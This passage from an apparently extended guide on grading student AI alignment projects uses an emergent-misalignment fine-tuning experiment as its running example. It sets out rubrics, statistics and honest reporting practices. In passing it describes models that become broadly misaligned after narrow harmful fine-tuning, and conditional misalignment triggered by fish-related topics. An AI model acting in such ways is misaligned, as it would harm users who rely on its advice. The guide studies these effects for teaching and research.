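| A testable question | A sentence naming the change, the outcome and a result that would count against the students' expectation | Names the change and the outcome, but doesn't say how small a drop would count as failure |
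| A baseline | The original model's rate on the same questions, with the same judge | Missing, so nobody can tell how much of the 20% came from the fine-tuning |
| A control that isolates the cause | Records showing that the models differ only in the thing under test | Both models saw the same harmful advice, but one also trained on extra examples |
| A measure that tracks the behaviour | A comparison of the judge's scores with the students' own reading of some answers | A standard judge, with no check by hand |
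| Enough samples and seeds | The number of answers per model and training runs per condition, with a reason for each | 200 answers per model, but only one training run each |
| Rival explanations tested | A check that would come out differently if another explanation were true | None |

The measurement criterion needs more attention here than it gets in RED. Biology students can usually assume that a ruler measures a shrimp accurately, but a judge model is less dependable. Students can check it by scoring perhaps 50 answers themselves, without knowing which model produced them, and comparing their scores with the judge's.

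The criterion for samples and seeds could easily reward groups for having more money, since they can buy more computing time and train more models. It would be fairer for graders to mark how students divided the computing time they had. If the two students could afford four training runs, training each model a second time would probably have been a better use of the money than trying two new mixtures of data, and they could earn most of the marks for explaining that choice. The number of answers and runs they need depends on the size of effect they want to detect, and having enough matters most when the result is null.

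The other criteria need level descriptions too. Here is a full set for the control.

| Mark | A control that isolates the cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no comparison model, or the grader can't tell from the write-up and log what it was |
| 1 | There is a comparison model, but it differs from the treated model in an unintended setting, such as the learning rate or the test questions |
| 2 | Starting model, settings and test questions match, but the students overlook another difference that could explain the result |
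| 3 | The students name that difference and explain how it could have affected the result |
| 4 | They also remove the difference, or test how much it matters |

The example project earns 2. The students used the same starting model, settings and questions, but the mixed model trained on the harmful advice plus the benign examples, so it trained on more data. If its rate had fallen sharply, the cause might have been the benign content or the extra training. They would get 3 for pointing this out.

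A score of 4 is harder to reach than it looks. Training the harmful-only model for longer would equalise the amount of training but expose that model to more harmful advice. Replacing some harmful examples with benign ones would keep the total the same but expose the mixed model to less. A better control is a third model trained on the same harmful advice plus an equal amount of ordinary text on unrelated subjects. If the benign examples lower the rate and the ordinary text doesn't, extra training alone is a poor explanation. A reader found a similar comparison missing from the ARENA group's attempt to reverse emergent misalignment.

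For rival explanations, the scale could run as follows.

| Mark | Rival explanations tested |
|---|---|
| 0 | The write-up offers no explanation for the result except the one the students favour |
| 1 | It mentions a general possibility, such as a bug or a noisy judge, without saying how that would produce this result |
| 2 | It names a specific alternative and explains how it would produce the figures observed |
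| 3 | It also describes a check that could tell the explanations apart, but the students didn't run it |
| 4 | The students ran the check, reported the outcome and adjusted their conclusion if necessary |

Suppose the write-up says that benign data has little effect and adds that "there may have been problems with the training". That earns 1. The students could earn 2 by saying that the benign examples might never have loaded, in which case both models received the same training and should differ only slightly. They could then earn 4 by comparing the number of training examples recorded for each run. This check takes a few minutes and no computing budget, so a group with little money can still earn full marks.

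The boundary between 2 and 3 on the control scale will still cause arguments, since students can mention a difference without really explaining its effect. Worked examples help. RED's training material illustrates many of the faults it lists with quotations from student answers, and a course could do the same with anonymous extracts from previous years.

### Does a rubric reward box-ticking?

One objection is that students who know the criteria will supply whatever earns marks, whether or not they understand it. They will add a paragraph on limitations, name a rival explanation and repeat the run with a second random seed just because the rubric mentions them. An AI agent with a copy of the rubric could do the same for them.

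Helix and colleagues were surprised that novices proposed next steps about as well as experienced students. They suggest this may be partly because many of the novices had been told to discuss future work in their posters, which they take as a sign that even beginners can plan ahead when asked. The instruction may also simply have taught students to include a section on future work. Both could be true, and the scores can't separate them. Many of the experienced students were also about to graduate, so they had less reason to plan further experiments.

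The level descriptions give some protection against stock phrases, which earn no more than a middle score. In BURET, students who suggested more trials or more temperatures without giving a reason typically scored 2 for next steps. To score 4, they needed a reason that drew on the science of their project. Similarly, on the two scales above, a general remark about bugs earns 1, and higher marks require details specific to the project. But an agent with access to the students' logs could supply those details too, so a rubric can't show who did the thinking.

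The other half of the objection, that rubrics penalise exploration, is more serious. All six criteria suit a project with a clear question, a comparison and a numerical result, but some good alignment projects don't fit that description. A group might examine a model's internals without knowing what they will find, or start with one question and discover a better one. If the grader compares the finished work only with the proposal, a group that abandoned a bad plan may score lower than one that carried it out.

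BURET can partly accommodate projects that aren't experiments, because it defines a design choice broadly enough to include any approach, technique or decision in planning a study. A group exploring a model's internals could be asked to justify its choice of layers and prompts. It would lose marks for having no control group only if it claimed a cause that its exploration couldn't establish.

If a project changes direction, the rubric can include a criterion for that change. The grader looks at what the students did when they got new evidence.

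| Mark | Responding to evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The log contains a result that undermines the plan, and nothing suggests that the students noticed |
| 1 | They changed the plan, or kept to it, without giving a reason |
| 2 | They give a general reason, such as wanting more data |
| 3 | A dated note links the decision to a particular result |
| 4 | The note also explains what they expected to learn next, and the write-up reports the earlier result along with the later one |

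Students who keep to their plan can also earn full marks. Otherwise, those whose first plan was sound would have an incentive to invent a change of direction.

Suppose the students in the example project plan to spend their remaining budget on a larger dose of benign data. First they read the 34 misaligned answers from the mixed model and notice that most came from the few general questions that touch on health. They write this down, drop the larger dose and test both models on two new question sets, one that mentions health and one that doesn't. They have abandoned half their proposal, so a grader working from the proposal alone might see an unfinished experiment. On this scale they could earn a 4, because the new test follows from something they saw and could prove them wrong. They may also have found a small case of the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues describe.

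The requirement to report the earlier result matters because students can also change course to get a better number. If the students had instead tried several score thresholds until the gap between the models widened, and then reported only the last one, that would have been a questionable research practice, meaning a choice that makes the results look stronger than they are. It would earn no more than 3 here, however carefully they had dated their notes, and they should lose marks for their conclusion too.

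The scale for responding to evidence has less research behind it than the other criteria. Helix and colleagues knew of no earlier instrument that measured how well students propose next steps for a project in progress, and their own measures what students say they would do rather than what they did. The Laboratory Course Assessment Survey, also used in the study of course length, measures whether students perceived iteration in their lab course, not how well they iterated. A course that adopts the scale should first have two graders try it on a few old projects and rewrite any level they disagree on.

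## How can a null result earn full marks?

A null result is a finding that the expected effect did not appear in the data. In the example project, the students expected benign examples to lower the rate of misaligned answers, but the rate barely moved. If they believe their grader wants a working remedy, they can drop an inconvenient training run, try other score thresholds until the gap widens, or call 3 points a promising reduction. A marking scheme has to give an honest report at least as many marks as any of these would earn.

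### Bending results towards the expected answer

The evidence that students do such things comes mostly from introductory physics. Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Confirming what we know*, read the lab notes of 107 groups who had tested whether the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on how far it swings. According to the simplified textbook formula it doesn't, but the formula is an approximation, and 40 groups measured precisely enough to detect the difference. The instructors wanted students to base their conclusions on the data, whatever the result.

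About 30% of the groups recorded at least one questionable research practice. A fifth of all groups interpreted their data without justification, for example by blaming an unnamed systematic error or by calling their measurements inaccurate for disagreeing with the formula. Three groups inflated their uncertainty to make two different measurements look the same. Among the groups with questionable practices, 90% wrote at some point that they were trying to confirm the formula. Groups with that aim got similar measurements to groups with no questionable practices, but were less likely to reject the formula when their own data contradicted it.

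The 30% includes notes that merely called a result "good" or a "concern", so it is not a rate of cheating. It also leaves out anything students didn't write down. In 2020, Smith, Stein and Holmes added surveys, interviews and video recordings. Students overwhelmingly expected labs to confirm known physics, and the videos suggested that questionable practices were more common than the notes had shown, even where instructors had told students the lab had another purpose.

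Grading students on their use of evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Not engaging with problems in the lab*, Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021) recorded seven groups measuring the acceleration of a beach ball. The acceleration fits neither of the two models the students had learned, because the surrounding air also pushes the ball upwards. The course graded students on whether their data justified their findings, and the class had just discussed confirmation bias, but three groups still failed to engage with the mismatch. Some of their discussions were about confirming a model, and others about getting through the assignment quickly. This was a single lab session, but it suggests that a line in a rubric is not enough by itself.

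Expecting a particular result can also help. Descamps, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab*, followed three students whose pendulum data disagreed with the formula. Because the students expected agreement, they checked their apparatus, plotted the data in several ways and argued about what it meant. Later their interpretation became biased, and the researchers think the instructions contributed by emphasising a choice between two answers. Students who expected 4.42% misaligned answers and got 17% also have a good reason to look for a bug. But they bias their findings if they check only disappointing results and stop checking once a number looks right. A grader can ask whether they ran the same checks on both models, and the assignment can list "these data can't settle it" as an acceptable conclusion.

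These habits may not last long. In a conference abstract, Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018) reported that preliminary analyses of later labs showed no evidence of the same biases. Unlike first-year physics students, alignment students have chosen a research topic, but they also often start from a published figure, and they may badly want a safety method to work. They also make more decisions that they could skew toward the result they want than someone timing a pendulum does, including the choice of judge, thresholds, test questions and seeds.

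### Do graders reward honest practice?

*Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* (2026) found no detectable relationship between the number of significant results in a thesis and its grade. This is some reassurance for students, who might reasonably fear that a null result will lose them marks. The researchers coded 300 theses from Tilburg University in the Netherlands without seeing the grades. Of the 287 that reported results for their main hypothesis, 43% had only non-significant results and 25% had only significant ones.

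No responsible practice correlated with the grade, including preregistration, power analysis (working out how much data a study needs), larger samples, and reporting effect sizes or confidence intervals. Mistakes didn't seem to affect the grade either, although 34 theses contained a statistical error that changed whether a result counted as significant. Only length correlated with the grade, and the correlation was weak (0.188).

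The study can't show that supervisors ignored good practice. Every thesis had passed, which narrows the range of grades, and only 11 were preregistered, too few to learn much about preregistration. The coders recorded whether a thesis had a power analysis, not whether the analysis made sense, so supervisors may have noticed differences in quality that the coding missed. Still, a grader who wants careful reporting to affect the mark should probably give it its own criterion instead of relying on an overall impression.

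Removing the penalty for null results may not be enough to change what students do. The Tilburg researchers cite a 2018 survey by Krishna and Peter in which more than 40% of psychology students admitted at least one questionable practice in their thesis, even though students generally didn't believe that supervisors rewarded significant results.

### When a null result is informative

A null result is informative if it is precise enough to rule out effects of a size that would matter. Whether the example project's result qualifies depends on simple arithmetic. The rate fell by 3 points, from 20% to 17%, with 200 answers from each model. If the answers are independent, the standard error of that difference is

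√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 200) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 3, runs from about −4.6 to 10.6 points. The benign data might have made the model slightly worse or cut the rate by more than half. A remedy that halves misalignment would matter a great deal, so this experiment is a weak test of the remedy.

Suppose instead that the students had collected 2,000 answers from each model and found rates of 20% and 19.5%. The interval would run from about −2.0 to 3.0 points. It still includes zero, so the difference would again not be statistically significant, but the students could now say that the second model's rate is at most about 3 points lower. If they had decided beforehand that any difference under 5 points was too small to be useful, they could conclude that there was no useful difference between the models.

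Before they start, students can estimate how many answers they need. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To have 80% power to detect a fall from 20% to 15%, students need about 900 answers from each model. With 200 from each, the power is only about 25%. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that includes a function for this calculation.

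Collecting 900 answers is realistic for a small project. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned on medical advice by asking it 168 questions eight times each, and 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) were misaligned. Eight answers to one question give less information than answers to eight different questions, because a question that provokes misbehaviour once will often do so again. Treating repeated samples as independent therefore understates the standard error, according to *evalci*, so 900 answers is a minimum when questions repeat.

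Equivalence testing is a formal statistical method for showing that a difference is too small to matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applies it to comparisons of training methods. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. Students who chose it afterwards could make almost any null result look decisive. Researchers then run two one-sided tests, which at the usual 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the larger version of the example project passes, because its interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.6, while the original version fails because its interval runs from −3.4 to 9.4.

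A precise null can also miss an effect that the test questions don't cover. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, misalignment appeared only in conversations about fish or the sea. An overall rate can hide changes in specific behaviours. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Equal percentages in the example project would therefore not show that the benign data had no effect.

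### Why more answers can't replace more training runs

The intervals above describe two particular models, but the students' question is about a training method. All the answers from one model are affected by the same chance details of its training, such as the order of the examples.

Counting such answers as independent evidence about the method is a mistake called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for student researchers, gives the example of a student whose network simulation records a million data packets in a single run. The student has one independent observation of the experiment, not a million. Krishnamachari advises reducing each run to one number and calculating the uncertainty from those numbers. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise counts each training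 run as one replication and treats saved versions of a model from the same run as repeated measurements.

The following invented figures show how much this can matter. The students train each model five times and collect 200 answers from every run.

| Seed | Harmful advice only | With benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 21% |
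| Average | 20.4% | 18.4% |

If the students pool the answers and treat the 1,000 in each condition as independent, the 95% interval for the 2-point fall runs from about −1.5 to 5.5. If they treat each run as one observation, the interval is about twice as wide, from about −5.2 to 9.2. The second interval is the right one for a claim about the method. It narrowly excludes a halving of the rate, so the result is evidence against a large benefit, but a fall of 5 points is still quite possible.

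The effect of the seed varies between setups. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a range of 7.7 percentage points between seeds for one fine-tuned model, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe the researchers tried. Other measures, such as the length of the model's reasoning, hardly varied. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) is a partial counterexample. The researchers varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning setup and found no strong cases of better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They changed the schedule, not just the seed, so students still need to measure the spread between seeds in their own project.

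Knopov and Shvai divide the variance of a comparison into real differences between runs and noise from a limited set of test items. Adding runs reduces both contributions, but adding test items reduces only the noise. In one of their case studies, two training methods differed by 0.006 on a performance scale with a maximum of 1, which was within the 0.01 margin for equivalence. But each method had only two runs, so the chance of confirming equivalence was about 3%. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs of each method, even if the methods were identical.

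A course project may not have enough computing time for 12 runs, or even for the 10 seeds Krishnamachari suggests as a minimum, but five can be feasible. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a replication study on traits that pass from one model to another through training data, used five fine-tuning seeds per condition. Its roughly 1,094 runs took about 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, or about half an hour per run, including generating the data and testing the models. Larger models would need more computing time, but students who have enough for one fine-tuning run often have enough for a few.

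### Marking the plan before the results arrive

Preregistration means writing a dated plan of the hypothesis, method and analysis before seeing the data. For a course, a page in a shared folder is enough. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one main measure and all the test conditions in advance, then reporting every condition, including those where the method didn't help. A plan for the example project might contain the following.

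| Item | What the students write | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence | Changing the thresholds after seeing the rates |
| Questions and judge | A saved list of general questions and a named judge model | Dropping questions on which the remedy did badly |
| Amount of data | Five seeds per condition and 200 answers per run | Stopping as soon as the gap looks good |
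| Smallest effect that matters | A fall from about 20% to 10% | Calling any gap important or any null decisive |
| Exclusions | Discard a run only if training crashes or most answers are incoherent | Discarding a run because of its result |
| Possible conclusions | Wording for a clear benefit, a benefit too small to matter and an unclear result | Forcing an unclear result into a yes or no |

The plan needn't be perfect. If the students find a fault in the judge after the first run, they should fix it, add a dated note and rescore both models. A grader can then distinguish a repair from a change made to widen the gap between the models' scores.

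The main study of preregistration in student work found limited benefits. *Evaluating the Pedagogical Effectiveness of Study Preregistration in the Undergraduate Dissertation* (Pownall, Pennington and colleagues, 2023) compared 52 British psychology students who preregistered their dissertations with 37 who didn't. Preregistering had no significant effect on students' attitudes to statistics or their acceptance of questionable practices. Students who preregistered did show a greater increase in how well they felt they understood open science, the movement for sharing plans, data and methods. Students said preregistering made their dissertations clearer and better organised, but also that it took time, required training and felt rigid.

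This null result can't settle the question. The researchers planned for 200 students and got 89. According to the published review by Logan (2023), in *Incorporating open research practices into the undergraduate curriculum increases understanding*, the smallest difference between groups that the study could reliably detect rose from 0.40 to 0.66 standard deviations. Preregistration might have a moderate effect that the study was too small to find. The students also weren't assigned to groups at random, and those who preregistered already felt more capable and motivated to do so. The study measured attitudes and self-reported understanding, so it can't show whether a dated plan changes what students do with their data. A grader can still compare the plan with the finished work.

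A plan also allows results-blind grading, in which the grader marks the question and the design before seeing the results. Some journals already review research this way, through Registered Reports. At the first stage, reviewers assess the question and method, and if they approve, the journal or review platform accepts the study in principle before anyone collects the data. At the second stage, they check, among other things, whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether the evidence justifies the conclusions. Pownall and colleagues published their study as a Registered Report. Logan, who handled the second stage, questioned them closely about the missing students and asked them to state, next to each result, whether the study could have detected an effect of that size. Logan then recommended the paper, even though most of its hypotheses had failed.

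In a course, the first stage might carry half the project marks. The grader reads the plan early enough for students to change it, marks the question and design, and points out serious weaknesses, such as only one training run per condition. In the second stage, the grader checks whether the students carried out the plan or explained their changes, and whether their conclusions fit the data. Neither stage gives more marks for finding a benefit than for a null result.

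Princeton's graded proposal already comes close to a first stage. The main drawback is time, because students need feedback before they spend most of their computing budget. If a course can't manage that, the grader can still mark the methods before seeing the results, though this gives less protection because students could have rewritten their question to suit the result. The method comes from research publishing, and the review of one paper doesn't show that it would make course marks fairer.

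### Listing every run

A plan does little good if students can carry it out several times and report only the best attempt. In the invented results, if the students had reported only seed 4, they would have shown a fall from 24% to 11%. With 200 answers per model, the interval for that fall would run from about 5.7 to 20.3 points. Every figure in their write-up would be correct, yet together they would look like strong evidence of a large benefit.

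The course should therefore require a list of all runs, including crashes and abandoned attempts. For each run, students give the date, seed, training data, settings and result, and say whether the write-up uses it and, if not, why. Most of this can come from the training logs, so the list adds little work. The grader can check the number of runs listed against the number of saved models or the computing bill.

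The list should cover analyses as well. Scoring the same answers with three judges and four thresholds gives 12 chances to find a gap. Students may try all 12, as long as they say so and give most weight to the one in their plan. *evalci* can also correct for multiple comparisons across every pair of models, not just the pairs a student might prefer to report.

Students shouldn't lose marks for a long list of failed runs, because they will learn to leave some out. A clearly explained crash can even earn credit, since it shows that the students were watching what their experiment did.

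### Claims no stronger than the data

The last part of honest reporting is the wording of the conclusion. A grader could mark it on this scale, whether the result is positive or null.

| Mark | Claims no stronger than the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | The claim contradicts the students' own results, or survives only because they left out some runs |
| 1 | The claim goes beyond the data, and the write-up gives no measure of uncertainty |
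| 2 | The write-up gives an interval, but the claim ignores it, for instance by treating "not significant" as "no effect" |
| 3 | The claim fits the interval and says which effects remain possible |
| 4 | The claim also keeps to the models, questions and number of training runs that the students tested |

The example project would earn a 1 for concluding that "benign data doesn't prevent emergent misalignment". It could earn a 4 by reporting a 3-point fall with an interval from −4.6 to 10.6, and explaining that a halving is still possible and that the interval doesn't account for differences between training runs. So a weak experiment can earn full marks for its conclusion, although it loses marks under the design criterion for its few samples and seeds.

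*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) shows how to report a study with one run per condition. The researchers say they lacked the resources for more, call their comparisons descriptive, and say that firm conclusions would need at least five seeds. In the same note, they mention statistical tests that use successive training steps as data, but warn that those steps aren't independent, so a strict grader might ask why they included the tests.

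The categories Stein and colleagues used for the pendulum notes can help a grader read conclusions. One was judging a method by whether its result was welcome. In an alignment project, a student might write "the judge worked well, since the rate fell". Another category was blaming a disappointing number on an unidentified error. Such sentences shouldn't lose marks automatically, because people do write "unfortunately" about sound experiments, but they are a reason to check whether the students would have accepted the same evidence if it had pointed the other way.

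### Low effort and broken code

Null results are easy to produce by accident, for example when the benign examples never load. A student who does very little work will also tend to find nothing. A teacher might therefore worry that giving credit for null results encourages students to hand in failed projects and expect marks for reporting the failure honestly.

Low effort is the easier of the two to deal with, because an informative null takes work. Suppose a group collects only 20 answers from each model and finds four misaligned answers from one and three from the other. The interval for the difference runs from about −18 to 28 points, which excludes almost nothing of interest. The group can earn marks for admitting this, but not for the precision of its experiment. Results-blind grading also lets graders catch the weak design before the students run it. They can also catch subtler attempts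 to game the grading, such as choosing a question so trivial that a null is certain or setting a margin so wide that any null will pass.

Broken code can produce a precise measurement of the wrong thing, so students should also include a positive control, a condition in which they have good reason to expect a clear effect. If the experiment misses that effect too, they can't trust its null. To test the judge, they could slip some plainly harmful answers into the batch and check that they get low scores. To test the remedy, they could train another model on mostly benign data. When Dubiński and colleagues used 70% to 90% benign recipes, misaligned answers to general questions disappeared. If the students' rate of misaligned answers stayed at 20% with a similar mixture, they should suspect their pipeline before the remedy.

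A failed control doesn't prove there is a bug, since the students' models and data are different. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed unrelated chat data into harmful fine-tuning sets and found only slight reductions in misalignment for some subjects, so the example project's small drop may be real. Finding out whether a bug caused it requires a closer look at the code, but students who ran and reported the controls have already done much of what a grader can fairly ask.

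Suppose two groups have the same budget. One trains each model five times, passes its controls and reports a 2-point fall in misalignment, with an interval from −5.2 to 9.2. The other trains each model once, happens to get 24% and 11%, and announces that benign data halves misalignment. The first group should get the higher mark, even though the second will probably have the more exciting poster, because a rubric that ranked them the other way would reward luck.

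## What should a short research write-up show?

A short write-up should state the students' claims, their methods, the evidence for each claim, and the limits of the work, including what they think could be wrong. Students have to commit to their conclusions in it because the code and logs don't show them. In the example project, the code and logs would look the same whether the students believed that benign data halves misalignment, that it does nothing, or that one training run per model can't settle the question. A grader who compares the write-up with the log can also see what the students left out.

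### Nanda's 12-hour research task

The clearest published example of judging people by one short investigation is the entrance test Neel Nanda set in 2025 for junior researchers applying to work with him through MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. His call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, asked them to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send him a write-up and an executive summary of what they had learned. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit, and they could spend up to two extra hours on the summary.

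Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant picks a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. Nanda values clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. A grader can assess truth-seeking and scepticism by checking whether students report the evidence against their own idea and say how they tried to prove themselves wrong.

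He strongly recommends using AI tools for both writing and code because he wants to know how well applicants would do research with the tools they would really use. Applicants are still responsible for the quality, and he rejects documents that "read like LLM slop", the fluent filler that language models tend to produce when nobody edits their output.

After the test, about 32 applicants go on to a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week project in pairs. Nanda then chooses about eight people for a 12-week research programme, largely based on that project. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same two stages and similar numbers for the 2026 edition, with applications due in December 2025.

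Parts of Nanda's approach don't transfer to grading a class, because he is selecting researchers. He has to find the strongest few dozen applicants, but he doesn't have to separate a bare pass from a fail or tell everyone where they lost marks. Whether a write-up teaches him something new also depends on what he already knows. A student who carefully repeats a familiar experiment might deserve a high mark without teaching an expert anything. Nanda calls his assessment "super noisy", and rejected applicants can apply again, which is rarely an option for a student with a bad grade.

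An unsigned analysis of applications across the whole fellowship gives another reason for caution. The information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts (MATS, 2026). A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, which tends to weaken such correlations. Nanda also runs his selection separately, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well his task works.

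### Stanford's 15-point rubric

In winter 2026, students in AA228V, Stanford's course on validating safety-critical systems, worked alone or in groups of up to four and wrote a graded report of four to six pages in the style of a conference paper. Stanford's *Final Project* lists the points for each criterion. The last column shows what the students in the example project could earn if they handed in a tidy report that ended by claiming that benign data reduces emergent misalignment.

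| Criterion | What the report must do | Points | Overclaiming report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Arrive | 2 | 2 |
| Problem | Describe the problem briefly and clearly for classmates | 2 | 2 |
| Approach | Describe the approach in the same way | 2 | 2 |
| Appropriateness | Justify this approach for this problem | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis and results | Analyse the approach with clearly described metrics and present the results | 1 | 1 |
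| Drawings, graphs and tables | Support the points in the text | 1 | 1 |
| Discussion and conclusion | Draw conclusions that follow from the results | 1 | 0 |
| Prior work | Cite and discuss related research, and credit other people's software | 1 | 1 |
| Structure | Use sections that make the report easy to follow | 1 | 1 |
| Writing quality | Define terms and avoid needless jargon | 1 | 1 |
| Abstract or overview | Include a reasonable one | 1 | 1 |
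| Total | | 15 | 14 |

A group loses one point for the false conclusion, which is 1% of the course grade, since the 15-point report counts for 15%. Eight of the 15 points are for clear presentation, and four are for reasoning about the experiment: two for justifying the approach, one for the analysis and one for the conclusion. Students get no points for naming a rival explanation or reporting a run that failed. Groups must explain who did what and describe the experiments in enough detail for a reader to reproduce them, but neither requirement has points of its own.

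The rubric is still a good checklist for a readable report, and two graders should agree on most of it. A course adapting it for alignment projects could move the two points for submission to the conclusion, which would triple the points a student can lose for overclaiming without lengthening the rubric.

### Matching claims to evidence

Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends that a paper make one to three specific claims, each worded no more strongly than the evidence allows. Researchers need only one trustworthy example to claim that something can happen. The students have 34 misaligned answers from a model trained with benign data, so if a few hold up when someone reads them, they could say that such a model still gives some misaligned answers. To claim that benign data generally reduces misalignment, they would need results from many models and datasets.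 They could also make a narrower claim about one model and one kind of bad advice, or say that their evidence is only suggestive.

Nanda also wants readers to know how researchers chose the examples they show. A write-up that quotes the three most shocking answers from the first model and three harmless ones from the second would make a 3-point gap look much larger than it is. The students could avoid this by also printing a few answers drawn at random from each model. He advises researchers to record which results came before they formed a claim and which came after, since a prediction that comes true is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards.

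In exploratory work, Nanda distrusts any result with a p-value above 0.001, a stricter threshold than most students use. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Even this threshold wouldn't protect a grader from selective reporting. If the students reported only seed 4 from the previous section's invented results and treated its answers as independent, they would get a p-value of about 0.0005, which meets Nanda's standard.

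Nanda suggests asking, before writing, "Could the evidence be true but the claim false?" Graders can use the same question. In the example project, both rates could be correct counts of the judge's decisions, but the claim that benign data made the model safer could still be false because the judge prefers short answers. Students who ask this question early enough have time to check. Nanda says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up, which is a good reason to ask students for a draft summary a week or two before the deadline.

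Nanda's advice is personal opinion, based on supervising more than 20 papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability. It is also meant for papers, and a grader needs some things that a reader of papers doesn't. Nanda tells researchers to compress a messy project into a short, coherent story and to cut or move whatever doesn't support it. He warns that this makes it tempting to ignore contradictory results. A student who follows the advice but forgets the warning will remove the failed runs and abandoned ideas that a grader most wants to see.

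Nanda counts a high-quality failed replication as a valuable contribution, but he points out that projects also fail through incompetence or bad luck. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a null result without some evidence that the researchers were competent. Students can provide this by reporting a control that worked, or at least by showing that the benign data loaded.

### A one-page template

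The following template, which no course has tested, combines Stanford's requirements with Nanda's advice and adds a place to report failures. It should fit on one page, with roughly 500 words and one small figure.

| Part | What students write | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One sentence naming the change, the outcome and the comparison | Whether it matches the proposal, or a dated note explains the difference |
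| Claim and confidence | One main claim, the models and questions it covers, and how sure they are of it, with a reason | Whether the claim and the confidence fit the interval and the number of runs |
| Key figure | One graph or table with sample sizes, number of runs and uncertainty | Whether one number, recalculated from the saved answers, comes out the same |
| Method | The model, data, test questions and judge, and every setting that differed between conditions | Whether the log shows the same settings |
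| Strongest rival explanation | The explanation most likely to overturn the claim, and how they tested it or would test it | Whether the test would come out differently if the rival were true |
| What failed | Crashed runs, abandoned ideas and checks that went wrong, with what changed as a result | Whether the list of runs contains anything missing here |
| Who did what | Each person's part in the design, code, analysis and writing, and what AI tools did | Whether it is specific enough to ask each student about |

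The confidence line will be new to most students. They might write "we're about 80% sure that a repeat with five seeds would find a fall of less than 10 points". A grader can't tell from one project whether 80% was the right number, so the mark should depend on the reason given for it. Students who are 95% sure after a single run have either misunderstood how much results can vary between seeds or left out evidence they should have included.

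The line about rival explanations allows only one, because students will otherwise list a dozen possible problems and leave the grader to work out which matter. Choosing the most serious threat to their own result tests their judgement better. They can put a longer list in an appendix.

### Two summaries of the same experiment

Both these paragraphs summarise the example project. The first is the kind a student might submit after asking a chatbot to make it sound professional.

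> Emergent misalignment is a serious obstacle to deploying language models safely. We tested benign data mixing as a mitigation and found that it reduced misaligned behaviour by 15%. This suggests that data-centric defences could help, but more research on larger models is needed.

The students filled in the template before writing the second. When they reached the line on rival explanations, they realised that the benign examples might never have loaded, so they went back to check the log.

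> We asked whether adding harmless examples to harmful medical advice makes a fine-tuned model less likely to give misaligned answers to general questions, and we can't tell yet. The model trained on harmful advice alone gave 40 misaligned answers out of 200 (20%), and the model that also saw harmless examples gave 34 out of 200 (17%; runs 1 and 2 in our log). The 95% interval for the drop is −4.6 to 10.6 points, and it covers only these two models, because we trained each one once. We're about 80% sure that the benefit in our setup is smaller than the 15 points that Kaczér and colleagues found. Their figure is well outside our interval, but another seed could change either rate. According to the log, the first model had 4,000 training examples and the second had 4,200, so the harmless data did load. Our main doubt is that the judge may score brief answers as safer. The harmless examples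 are short, so the second model may have learned to answer briefly. We could test this by scoring 50 answers ourselves without knowing which model wrote them, but we ran out of time.

A grader can mark both on the earlier scales for claims and rival explanations. A third scale can cover how well students connect evidence to their claims. A claim with no evidence earns 0, and a number that readers can't interpret earns 1. Students earn 2 for giving the counts and the comparison, 3 for also explaining how these bear on the claim, and 4 if the grader can trace the numbers to particular runs.

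| Criterion | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claims no stronger than the data | 1: claims a benefit and gives no uncertainty | 4: fits the interval and keeps to the two models |
| Rival explanations tested | 0: offers none | 3: explains the main doubt and how to test it, but the students didn't run the test |
| Evidence tied to the claim | 1: "15%" of what, and from how many answers? | 4: gives counts, comparison and run numbers |
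| Total out of 12 | 2 | 11 |

The 15% in the first summary is correct, since 17 is 15% lower than 20, but many readers will take it for a fall of 15 percentage points, which is five times the actual fall of 3. In the second summary, a grader could argue for a 4 on rival explanations because the students ruled out the loading error. The score is 3 because the students themselves considered the judge a bigger worry but didn't check it.

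### Length limits, public posting and peer review

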